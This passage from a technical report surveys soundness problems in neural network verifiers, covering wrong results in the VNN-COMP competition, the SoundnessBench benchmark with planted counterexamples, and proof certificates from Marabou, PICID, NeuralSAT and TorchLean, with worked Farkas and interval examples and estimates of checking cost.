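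| Tool | Wrong results | Problems solved | Where the wrong results occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | logic formulas written as networks |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
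| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | logic formulas written as networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench |

These published counts combine false "verified" answers with "violated" answers that came without a valid counterexample, so they are not counts of false proofs alone. The second kind of error is much less dangerous because a user can discover it by running the supplied input.

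The penalties affected the ranking. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" in place of its 94 wrong results, it would have scored about 1,866 points rather than 1,725.5 and finished third rather than fourth.

Five tools had no detected wrong results: PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v and Vibecheck. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems and came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The competition can detect a false "verified" only if another tool finds a counterexample, so any of the five could still have given wrong answers.

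SobolBox shows how weak this test can be. It samples a network's outputs, uses an optimiser to look for more extreme ones, and reports "verified" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition accepted 204 of them as correct. On the image-generation benchmark, SobolBox got credit for nine "verified" answers, one more than any other tool. Most or all of these answers may well be true, but SobolBox did not prove any of them.

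In 2026, ACT answered "verified" on all 200 problems in a benchmark of vision transformers, which are networks that process images in patches. α,β-CROWN did so on 123 and Vibecheck on 111, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the problems. Marabou also reported 100% on a vision transformer benchmark in 2023, and that result later turned out to be unsound. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the scores alone can't rule out that its result is unsound too.

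### Benchmarks with known answers

One remedy is to use problems whose answers the designers already know. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, the source of the "logic formulas" in the table, uses 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones. It encodes each formula as a small ReLU network, in which a counterexample corresponds to an assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula. Four tools solved all 100 problems correctly. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using such known answers as ground truth in future scoring.

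Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, wanted problems closer to ordinary image robustness. Most verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, using the same attacks that researchers use to fool networks. If that search succeeds, the verifier answers "violated" and never runs the code that produces proofs. Testing that code therefore requires problems with counterexamples that are hard to find.

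Zhou and colleagues planted the counterexample during training. For each chosen input, they picked a random point within the permitted distance and a random wrong label. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals, giving the wrong label at that point and the right label at any point that an attack could find nearby.

The goals interfere with each other. If the wrong label wins by a large margin at the planted point, attacks find that point more easily, so the training stops rewarding the margin once it reaches a set limit. Correcting the network at newly attacked points also tends to undo earlier corrections, so the training reuses points from several recent rounds. After training, Zhou and colleagues discarded every case in which a stronger attack found a counterexample or the network classified the planted point correctly. They also included problems with no planted counterexample,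 so that developers could not assume that "violated" was always the right answer.

The result was 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The networks vary in architecture and use ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units. Any verifier that answers "verified" on a problem with a planted counterexample is wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample.

The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Huan Zhang, who leads the α,β-CROWN team, co-authored the benchmark.

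VNN-COMP has since adopted versions of SoundnessBench. In 2025 every problem in it had a counterexample, so a "verified" answer indicated a bug. The 2026 version had 60 problems, and five tools each proved 14 of them. Most tools found few of the counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, but NeuralSAT found only 13, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, but their tool gave one wrong result on it. That reduced its total from 590 points to 440, and it lost first place to Vibecheck, which had 530.

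SoundnessBench can only catch a verifier that claims to have proved a false property. A tool with a serious bug may pass because it is too weak to answer anything but "unknown" on these problems. Passing is also little evidence that the code is correct in parts the verifier never runs on these networks.

### Rounding faults and programming errors

A rounding fault can occur even when a program implements its method as intended, because the method assumes real arithmetic and the computer doesn't provide it. A programming error is a mistake in implementing the method, and would give wrong answers even with perfect arithmetic.

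Most of the 1,135 wrong results in 2026 probably came from programming errors. Agate produced 955 of them. Its developer, David Shriver, traced the problem to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission, and has since fixed it. None of Agate's counterexamples were accepted, so this bug probably caused nearly all of its penalties. Marabou's false 100% in 2023 came from problems in its use of an external solver.

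The published results don't identify the causes for the other tools. The scoring rules also hide many rounding faults, since a counterexample whose output misses by less than 10⁻⁴ brings no penalty, so seeing few of them is not good evidence that they are rare.

A verifier that misreads its input files can also give a valid proof of the wrong statement. A misprinted inequality could have caused the same error in the Kepler proof. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that verifiers usually work on a translation of the network into the ONNX file format, which has no precise mathematical definition. For instance, the ONNX documentation uses a single sentence to describe what a convolution computes. VNN-LIB, the language used to state the property to prove, also lacked a precise definition. Each team wrote its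 own program to read VNN-LIB files, and these programs differed in small ways. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made software for reading it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Outward rounding would not have helped Agate, and a bug-free β-CROWN would still have missed the backdoor that depends on the number format. ACT checks its bounds against sampled runs of the network, yet it still gave ten wrong results. Sampling can reveal a bound that excludes an output the network produced in one of those runs, but it leaves the inputs in between untested.

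Testing tools and comparing their results have revealed many of these faults, but neither method gives a user reason to believe a particular "verified" answer. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for such answers as a long-term goal of the competition.

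## Network verifiers that output certificates

A verifier that uses activation splitting can support the answer "verified" by writing out its search tree. The root describes the original problem, each inner node divides a problem in two according to the phase of one ReLU, and each leaf contains a proof that its case is impossible. The layers of the network give linear equations. The input region, the chosen phases and the assumption that the output breaks the property give linear inequalities. The proof at each leaf must show that these equations and inequalities have no common solution.

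### Farkas' lemma

Write the whole list as Ax ≤ b, with one inequality in each row and each equation as a pair of opposite inequalities. Farkas' lemma states that no x satisfies Ax ≤ b exactly when there is a vector of multipliers λ ≥ 0 with

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

For example, take the two inequalities

- x + 2y ≤ 2
- −2x − 4y ≤ −5.

Adding twice the first inequality to the second cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≤ −1, so the multipliers are λ = (2, 1). Any x and y that satisfied both inequalities would also satisfy 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no such x and y exist.

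The same argument works in general. If some x satisfied Ax ≤ b, then multiplying by λ would give 0 = λᵀAx ≤ λᵀb < 0. A checker relies only on this half of the lemma. The other half, which is harder to prove, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the system has no solution, so every impossible leaf has a proof of this kind. A linear programming solver finds the multipliers. The checker then needs only one pass over the nonzero entries of A to verify them, as Gokavarapu (2025) points out in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*.

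### Bounds derived during the search

Many leaves also depend on facts that the verifier worked out along the way. The small network from the start of this report is an example. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [0, 1], its two units compute z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the claim is that z₁ + z₂ stays below 1.2. If the first unit is active, z₁ equals x₁ − x₂, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

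- x₁ ≤ 1
- −x₂ ≤ 0
- −x₁ + x₂ − z₂ ≤ −1.2.

These add up to −z₂ ≤ −0.2, which is not a contradiction because the listed inequalities allow z₂ to be 0.2 or more. Adding a fourth inequality, z₂ ≤ 0, gives 0 ≤ −0.2, a contradiction that closes the leaf.

The fourth inequality holds in this case. Since x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second unit's input is at most zero, so its output is zero. But the last step uses the definition of the ReLU, which is not a linear inequality, so multipliers alone cannot justify it. The certificate therefore needs a lemma that gives multipliers proving x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 and names a fixed rule for deriving z₂ ≤ 0 from it. If a checker accepted such bounds without proof, a bug in the verifier's bounding code could close a leaf that contains a counterexample.

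### Marabou's first certificates

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to the verifier Marabou. They knew of no earlier verifier that could prove its "verified" answers correct. Marabou describes each case by equations Ax = 0 and a lower and upper bound on every variable.

A leaf stores one multiplier, of either sign, for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results to get a single equation, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0. It then computes the largest value the left side can take within the bounds, and if that value is negative, the equation has no solution there. This is Farkas' lemma, except that the leaf omits the multipliers for the bounds because the checker can read them off the coefficients cᵢ.

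A single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and many of those bounds aren't used in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore doesn't store a proof of each one. It keeps two vectors per variable, which record how the current lower and upper bounds follow from the original bounds and those introduced by splits. When it derives a new bound from older ones, it combines their vectors. It stores a step as a separate lemma only if the step uses a ReLU rule that no combination of equations can express.

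The checker first compares the root with the query. It then walks down the tree and updates the equations and bounds at each split, much as the Kepler checker computed its boxes from the cuts. At every inner node, it confirms that the two children correspond to the two phases of a ReLU in the network. It never has to divide, which helps limit rounding error.

Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. They ran 180 queries, and Marabou returned "verified" on 113. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the search. Isac and colleagues switched off the parts of Marabou's bound tightening that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably leaves out the slowdown from running without them.

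The certificates had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query. The check failed on 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries, probably because of rounding in Marabou's arithmetic. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver (a general program for deciding logical formulas that contain arithmetic), which proved each one impossible in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right, and the only errors were in some of its supporting vectors.

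A user of these certificates has to trust the C++ checker and its floating-point arithmetic, as well as cvc5 for any repaired leaves. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts producing a proof, and the certificate doesn't cover this preprocessing. A mistake there could result in a valid proof about a different problem.

No known method keeps such certificates short in every case. Isac and colleagues explain that a method that always produced polynomial-size certificates would prove NP = coNP, which most computer scientists expect to be false. In Marabou, certificate size depends mainly on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks.

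But much of a typical proof is unnecessary. Isac and colleagues minimised proofs by removing lemmas that the final contradictions don't depend on. Their best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

### A checker in Imandra

Marabou's C++ checker could make the same kinds of rounding and programming errors as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement, Imarabou, in Imandra, an industrial system that can run a program and prove theorems about it. Imandra's real numbers are exact, so the checker avoids rounding errors. The theorems apply to the code that runs, without a translation step.

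Desmartin and colleagues proved that if the multipliers at a leaf pass the check, the equations and bounds there have no solution. They also proved that the two phases of a ReLU cover every possible input to it, and that each of Marabou's eight rules for deriving one bound from another through a ReLU is valid. Imandra found the proofs of all eight rules automatically.

They left it to future work to combine these facts into a proof that the property holds whenever Imarabou accepts a certificate. Until someone proves this, a mistake in how the program traverses the tree could go unnoticed. Immler's proof about the Lorenz solver did cover this kind of bookkeeping.

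On 90 queries about a network that steers a small robot, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to solve the queries and write the proofs. The C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average, while Imarabou took about 106 seconds, some 2,000 times as long. Solovyev and Hales saw a similar slowdown in their early tests of the Kepler inequalities, and later optimisation reduced it considerably. Desmartin and colleagues think much of Imarabou's slowdown comes from data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so faster data structures may help here too.

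### PICID and a standard proof format

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) gave up a formally verified checker for speed in *PICID*, a verifier built on Marabou. PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a format SMT solvers already used, so an existing program called Carcara can check them. Carcara is written in Rust and uses exact arithmetic. It is not formally verified, but it is much smaller than PICID and was not written for it. Other software can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle/HOL for a stricter check.

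In PICID, Marabou handles the linear arithmetic, and a separate program, CaDiCaL, selects which phases to try. CaDiCaL solves formulas made of true-or-false variables, here one for each ReLU, and produces its own proof. PICID merges this proof with Marabou's, so the user doesn't have to trust CaDiCaL either.

PICID also uses the proofs to shorten the search. The multipliers at a leaf show which bounds the contradiction depends on. Suppose the verifier has fixed ten phases on the way to a leaf, but the contradiction depends on only two of them. Then those two phases can never occur together in the input region, and PICID can skip every other branch that contains both. On "verified" queries that both tools solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format.

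The next table gives PICID's results without parallel processing. The times are averages over the queries it verified. The MNIST figures count subqueries because PICID has to split each MNIST property into nine.

| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Answered "verified" | Valid certificates | Search (s) | Check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 95 | 94 | 631 | 503 |
| Cersyve | 64–198 | 8 | 5 | 128 | 45 |
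| SafeNLP | 128 | 246 | 200 | 165 | 67 |
| MNIST | 512–1,024 | 209 | 201 | 367 | 18 |

PICID wrote no certificate for 54 of these 558 answers because Marabou's preprocessing had already settled the queries. Preprocessing is still outside the proof, as it was in 2022, so the user has to trust the program for about one answer in ten.

Carcara fully accepted 500 of the 504 certificates that PICID wrote. Of the other four, two were invalid and two had holes. A hole is a step that PICID marks as unproved because its own test showed that a set of multipliers doesn't work.

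PICID also gave one wrong answer, reporting "verified" on a Cersyve query for which Marabou found a counterexample. The certificate had holes, which marked the parts of the search where the error could lie. A user who insisted on a complete certificate would have rejected the answer. Without certificates, finding the error would have depended on running a second verifier and comparing the results.

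Running PICID on 16 cores raised the number of verified ACAS Xu queries to 110, but 11 of the resulting certificates were too large for Carcara to check within its limits. Each parallel worker produces its own part of the proof, and these parts contain duplicate reasoning.

General SMT solvers could also produce Alethe proofs, but they cannot replace a specialised search. cvc5 works well on single leaves, as the 77 repairs showed, but in preliminary tests on whole networks it solved none of the ACAS Xu queries within two hours.

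### NeuralSAT's shorter proofs

NeuralSAT also combines phase choices with a separate solver for the arithmetic. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, mentioned proof generation as a possible use of this design. In 2025, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen presented a proof format and a checker for it.

According to Isac and colleagues, NeuralSAT's proofs are compact because they leave out many details, which the checker must fill in. The checker does this by repeatedly calling a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which computes in floating point and becomes part of the trusted code base. Jia and Rinard's false "verified" answers came from a verifier that relied on the same type of solver.

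On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT verified 135 queries and PICID verified 95. NeuralSAT took 76 seconds on average, and PICID took 631. But NeuralSAT's checker confirmed only 58 of its 135 results. Another 22 checks ran out of time or memory, and there was no proof for the remaining 55. On queries that every tool solved, checking took 731 seconds for NeuralSAT and 114 for PICID. The PICID team made these measurements and couldn't generate NeuralSAT's proofs on the other benchmarks because of technical problems, so NeuralSAT's own developers might get better results.

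A certificate also protects users only if someone asks for it. The 2026 verifier competition did not require proofs, and NeuralSAT was among the tools that gave wrong results there.

### What a bound-propagation certificate would contain

Isac and colleagues say that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, and they cite two, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They don't list α,β-CROWN, which solved the most problems in the 2026 competition, as one of them. They acknowledge that PICID can't handle networks as large as the leading tools can, because it doesn't use those tools' fast symbolic bounding methods. Isac and colleagues consider these methods inherently complex to prove.

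α,β-CROWN and similar verifiers pass linear bounds through the network, usually on a GPU. Suppose that the input s of a ReLU lies in [l, u], where l is negative and u is positive. On this interval the output lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and above the line αs for any α between 0 and 1. In the small network both units have inputs in [−1, 1], so

z₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

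Adding the two gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, which proves the claim with no splits. Input splitting needed four boxes, and activation splitting needed two cases.

This calculation is easy to check. Gokavarapu calls such a proof a dual bound certificate. If λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β, then every solution of Ax ≤ b satisfies gᵀx ≤ β. The test is the same as for Farkas multipliers, except that the combined left-hand sides must equal a chosen expression, gᵀx, instead of zero. In the example, the two lines supply the inequalities and both multipliers are 1.

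For a larger network, the certificate would have to contain:

- the splits that lead to each leaf;
- an interval for the input of every ReLU whose phase is still open, with a proof of that interval;
- the slope α of each lower line;
- a nonnegative multiplier for each split condition that the bound uses;
- the final bound on the output, for comparison with the property.

The α and β in α,β-CROWN's name stand for two of these items, the slopes and the multipliers. Much of the tool's computation goes into choosing good values for them, but any slope between 0 and 1 and any nonnegative multiplier give a valid bound. The check therefore doesn't rely on the optimiser being correct. A poor choice would only make the bound too weak to close the leaf.

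Proving the intervals will probably take most of the computation. Each interval in a deep layer requires a bound calculation through all the earlier layers, using their intervals. A network with thousands of open units needs thousands of these calculations, some of which change from leaf to leaf. The checker would also have to repeat them in exact arithmetic or with outward rounding. Some leaves that passed narrowly on the GPU would then fail, and the verifier would have to tighten their bounds or split them again.

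*TorchLean* (2026) describes a system in Lean that checks proofs of this kind. An external solver supplies the bounds, and the checker repeats the calculation for each node of the network. It confirms that the dimensions match, that each operation is the one the network uses, that every node comes after the nodes it depends on, and that the bounds follow from those of earlier nodes. It also checks the phase choices and the final property. The user doesn't have to trust the external solver, but does have to trust Lean and *TorchLean*'s definitions of the operations. The system's workflows differ in how much of the argument Lean proves and how much it takes from outside, so a user has to check which workflow produced a given result.

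*TorchLean* uses one description of the network for both running and verifying it, which avoids the imprecise file formats that Cordeiro and colleagues criticise.

Gokavarapu proposes a more general design, in which one tree can contain both input and activation splits, and each leaf can have either a Farkas certificate or a dual bound. The design also includes a rule for learning from finished branches. For example, if the output is at most 0 on one half of a region and at most 1 on the other, the verifier can reuse the fact that the output is at most 1 on the whole region.

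The design has no implementation or experiments, and some details still need correcting. Gokavarapu suggests reusing a combined bound anywhere in the search, but the proof covers only the region that the two halves make up. If that region is only part of the original region, using the bound elsewhere could be unsound. The main algorithm, as printed, also never returns "verified" and ends with "unknown" even when no branches are left.

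### Proving the verifier correct instead

Every answer needs its own certificate. A single proof that the verifier is correct would cover all its answers, and nobody would need to store or check millions of leaves.

Desmartin and colleagues argue that proving a mature verifier correct is close to infeasible, because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Developers of SMT solvers faced the same problem and chose to have their solvers produce proofs instead. Certificates also let developers change a verifier's search heuristics without changing the checker.

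Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives another reason to want certificates. A network is usually one component of a larger system. In her example, a network controls the acceleration of a car following another car. The proof that the cars never collide uses differential equations and assumes that the network brakes hard enough in certain situations. The language Vehicle can pass such an assumption to Marabou and the rest of the argument to the proof assistant Agda. Without a certificate for the assumption, the whole safety proof depends on Marabou being free of bugs.

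The alternative is to choose a verification method simple enough to prove correct. Tobler and colleagues did this with the robustness certifier that Murray later examined. The certifier compares the winning label's lead with a Lipschitz constant L times the permitted distance. L is computed from the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

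A program can only approximate these norms. If it approached them from below, L could be too small, and the certifier might accept an image that is not robust. Tobler and colleagues therefore use Gram iteration, which approaches the norms from above. The program computes L once for each network, and after that checking an image takes only one comparison per rival label. Murray's version of the certifier takes milliseconds per input, and Murray ran it on a test set of 500,000 entries. At that speed the certifier can test every input a network receives, while PICID needs minutes for a typical query.

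The method is simple, but it proves only robustness and rejects many images that are in fact robust, because L describes the worst case over all possible inputs. Tobler and colleagues tested it on networks trained to keep L small. Computing the norms in exact fractions is too slow for large networks. Murray replaced the fractions with double-precision arithmetic and a running bound on the rounding error, and proved that the result is never below the true norm.

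Verifying a more capable tool has so far worked only at a very small scale. Isac and colleagues mention Rocq-NN-Roll, a 2026 verifier that its developers proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq. It handles networks with only a few neurons, whereas PICID has produced certificates for networks with 1,024 neurons. Certificates are therefore currently the more practical choice for properties other than robustness, or for networks not trained with verification in mind. A verified certifier takes much less computation when checking the robustness of a suitably trained network on many inputs.

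AI tools could weaken the case against verifying a whole verifier, which rests largely on how much work the proof would take. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems, but those proofs don't cover Murray's Python program.

A checker that uses exact arithmetic does not account for rounding in the network. Marabou's certificates treat each layer as an exact sum, as Tobler and colleagues' proof does. A network like those Murray altered to defeat Tobler and colleagues' certifier could therefore have a valid Farkas certificate and still misclassify an image inside the verified region.

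## An interval certificate for a small network, and where the comparison breaks down

Marabou and PICID produce certificates that record splits on ReLU phases. Input splitting is closer to what the mathematicians did, because it cuts a box into smaller boxes. A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to show an input-splitting certificate in full.

### A certificate for two ReLUs

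The network computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

and the claim is that y ≤ 0.8 for every x in [0, 1]. The output equals x up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that, so the claim is true with a margin of 0.3.

On the whole interval, the first unit's output lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [0, 0.5], so interval arithmetic puts y in [−0.5, 1]. The upper bound is too high, so the verifier splits the interval at 0.5. The left half passes, but the upper bound on the right half is again 1, so the verifier splits that half at 0.75.

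| Leaf | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0] | [0, 0.5] |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.5, 0.75] | [0, 0.25] | [0.25, 0.75] |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.75, 1] | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.75] |

A certificate in the style of the hyperbolic-manifold tree needs four entries. In the last one, 0 means "halve this box" and 1 means "bound y on this box":

- network: hidden weights 1 and 1, hidden constants 0 and −1/2, output weights 1 and −1
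- region: 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- property: y ≤ 4/5
- tree: 0, 1, 0, 1, 1

With several inputs, each cut would also have to name the input it halves.

The checker first confirms that the leaves cover the region. It starts from [0, 1] and computes both halves of every cut itself, so a gap can occur only if the list ends early. For example, the list 0, 1, 0, 1 ends before reaching [0.75, 1], so the checker must reject it.

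Next the checker recomputes the bound on each leaf with outward rounding. Every endpoint here is a multiple of 1/4, which a computer stores exactly, but the nearest double to 0.8 is slightly too large. The checker therefore compares fractions instead, and cross-multiplying shows that 3/4 is at most 4/5 because 15 is at most 16. Trained weights are rarely this convenient, so outward rounding matters at every step when the network uses them.

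The checker must also confirm that the network and the property are the intended ones. Suppose the deployed network has an output weight of +1 where the certificate has −1. The deployed network's output reaches 1.5 at x = 1, but the certificate still passes because it is a valid proof about a different network. *TorchLean* lists more realistic versions of this mistake, such as a wrong padding convention, attention mask or batch axis.

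A misstated property is just as dangerous. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read claims of formal proof, shows two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. But if someone typed the region above as [0, 0.1], the result would be a true statement with a valid proof, and it would cover only a tenth of the inputs.

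Mathematicians deal with this by reading the final theorem, but nobody can check a network's weights by reading them. According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, each ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, and the largest network in its tests has 58 million. So a program has to compare the weights in the certificate with those in the deployed file, and that program becomes part of the trusted code base.

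### Fewer leaves, harder leaves

Activation splitting proves the same claim with two leaves. The first unit is active on the whole region, so only the second needs a split.

- If the second unit is inactive, then x ≤ 0.5 and y = x. A counterexample would also need −x ≤ −0.8, and adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.3.
- If it is active, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The variable cancels, and 0.5 is below 0.8.

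Both methods make their first cut at x = 0.5. They differ on the right half, where linear reasoning avoids the dependency problem.

The difference grows as the margin shrinks. On a box of width w to the right of 0.5, the interval bound is 0.5 + w. Bisection therefore needs 65 leaves to prove y ≤ 0.51, and it never terminates on y ≤ 0.5, although that bound is also true. Splitting into the two activation cases proves both bounds.

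Bound propagation does even better, proving the claim without any cuts. The second unit's output is at least α(x − 0.5) for any α between 0 and 1, so y is at most x − α(x − 0.5), which never exceeds 1 − α/2 on [0, 1]. Any α from 0.4 to 1 therefore proves the claim, and α = 1 proves y ≤ 0.5. The certificate's tree is now a single leaf labeled with α, but the checker must handle linear expressions and verify that the line α(x − 0.5) lies below the ReLU. The Kepler programs made a similar trade when they used Taylor bounds instead of plain intervals.

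### Five inputs or seven hundred

The comparison with the Kepler inequalities works best for networks that control machines, because their inputs are a few physical quantities. The Kepler inequalities have at most six variables, and the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs.

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how similar the problems can be. It explains how to prove that a controlled system settles at its resting point. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and that falls at every step. The first worked example has two inputs, each between −2 and 2.

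V only needs to decrease where it is below some level ρ, and that region of the input space is usually not a box. So the verifier takes a surrounding box and proves that at every point in it, either V decreases and the next state stays in the box, or V is at least ρ. Flyspeck also used disjunctions to handle regions that were not boxes.

The resting point causes a familiar difficulty because V stays at zero there, so the inequality holds with equality. The Kepler proof treated such points separately. The tutorial's code instead checks only that the result is below 10⁻⁶, not below zero, which is easier to prove but allows V to rise slightly near the resting point. The script then prints a status such as "verified" but not the branch-and-bound tree.

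Halving one input's range helps less in image networks because they have many more inputs. Suppose a hidden unit adds n inputs with equal weights and equal ranges. Halving one input's range then narrows the range of the sum by 1/(2n) of its width, which is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) found that simple rules for choosing which input's range to halve work reasonably well on ACAS Xu, but that no such rule makes the method scale to networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs.

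Measurements on image networks can hide this problem because they count only the queries that a tool solved. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) tested a new version of the verifier CORA that can split either inputs or ReLUs. On one image benchmark, it verified 18 queries, found counterexamples for 128 and left about 34 unanswered. It never needed to split on the queries that a simpler version also solved. The trees are tiny because a query that needed a large one would have run out of time and been left out of the count.

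None of the replies about the amount of computation helps much with images, where a certificate has to use activation splits or propagated linear bounds. Such a certificate can still separate the search from the checker, as the mathematicians do, but its leaves can't be as simple as theirs.

### How large the trees are

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reports how many subproblems α,β-CROWN examined on three competition benchmarks where it splits inputs, with and without an improvement called clipping.

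| Benchmark | Queries verified | Subproblems | With complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 138 | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 |
| lsnc (neural controllers) | 40 | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 194 | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 |

(Clipping also raised the number of verified ACAS Xu queries to 139.)

The ACAS Xu figure comes to roughly 52,000 subproblems per verified query. If every cut makes two parts, about half of these are leaves. The count depends heavily on the tool. On the same benchmark, Koller and colleagues report an average of 1,611 subproblems and a maximum of 133,438, and their refinement of the input region lowers the average to 652. Their averages include queries with counterexamples, which can end early.

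These trees are not large by mathematical standards. The hyperbolic-manifold tree has about 930 million leaves and the original Noperthedron tree has 18 million. Some control problems reach that size. On a quadrotor task, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping. With complete clipping, it finished in about 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems.

A linear bound that cannot prove a property on a whole box may still prove it on part of the box. Clipping uses this information, which a verifier normally discards, to shrink the box to the unproved part. In the small network, α = 0 gives the bound y ≤ x, which fails on [0, 1] as a whole but proves the claim wherever x ≤ 0.8. On the remaining interval, [0.8, 1], interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the proof needs one clip and one leaf instead of three leaves.

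A certificate with clips needs extra checks, because the remaining boxes no longer cover the region. The checker has to confirm that the linear bound proves the property on each discarded part, and it has to check the rounding of the new endpoint. If the verifier stores 0.8 as the nearest double, the remaining box starts slightly too far to the right and leaves a narrow gap. Rounding the endpoint down closes the gap.

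### What a check would cost

A million leaves at one millisecond each take about 17 minutes on one processor core. With the 3,000-fold slowdown that Solovyev and Hales first estimated for formal checking, they would take about 35 days. The next table also applies the slowdown of about 500 from the finished Flyspeck computation and the slowdown of 4.3 that Immler measured for a compiled, verified solver.

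| Tree | 1 ms per leaf | × 4.3 | × 500 | × 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ACAS Xu query, 26,000 leaves | 26 seconds | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours | 22 hours |
| One million leaves | 17 minutes | 72 minutes | 5.8 days | 35 days |
| Quadrotor task, 556 million leaves | 6.4 days | 28 days | 9 years | 53 years |

These are rough estimates. One millisecond is a round number that allows about 77 nanoseconds for each of the roughly 13,000 multiplications in an interval evaluation of an ACAS Xu network. However, the measured trees rely on linear bounds, which take longer to check than plain intervals, and plain intervals would need many more leaves. The ratios also come from different calculations on different machines.

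Still, for an ordinary ACAS Xu query, the choice of checker matters more than the number of leaves. Compiled code could check such a query in minutes, but we would have to trust the compiler. A verified checker isn't necessarily that fast. Imarabou, for example, was slow.

Leaves are independent, so a checker can divide them among all available processors. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) similarly splits a search into independent problems by dividing up the possible starting positions of two aircraft. With 1,000 cores, the 35 days become 50 minutes and the 53 years become 19 days, but the total processor time to be paid for stays the same.

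Compressing a certificate can mean storing its tree in a smaller file or finding a tree with fewer leaves. Storage is rarely a problem for input splitting, because the tree records only cuts. One bit can distinguish a cut from a leaf, and three more can identify which of the five inputs is cut, so the average ACAS Xu tree fits in about 16 kilobytes if the checker recomputes the bounds by a fixed rule. A smaller file doesn't reduce checking time unless the tree also has fewer leaves. Clipping removes between 52% and 96% of the subproblems in the table of benchmarks, although each remaining one may take longer to check. A better formulation of the problem can also shrink the tree, as it did for the Noperthedron.

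### When the network changes

The Kepler conjecture needs only one successful check, which others repeat just to be sure. A neural network needs a new proof every time its developers retrain it, because the weights change. If they replace the network every month, a check that takes 35 days finishes too late to be useful.

An interval tree may still be a valid proof after small changes to the weights, because it contains no numbers that depend on them. Suppose retraining changes the second output weight in the example from −1 to −0.9. The bound on the last leaf becomes 1 − 0.9 · 0.25 = 0.775, and the old tree still proves the claim. With a weight of −0.7 the bound is 0.825 and the leaf fails, but cutting it once more gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.7375. The verifier would have to repair one leaf and could keep the rest.

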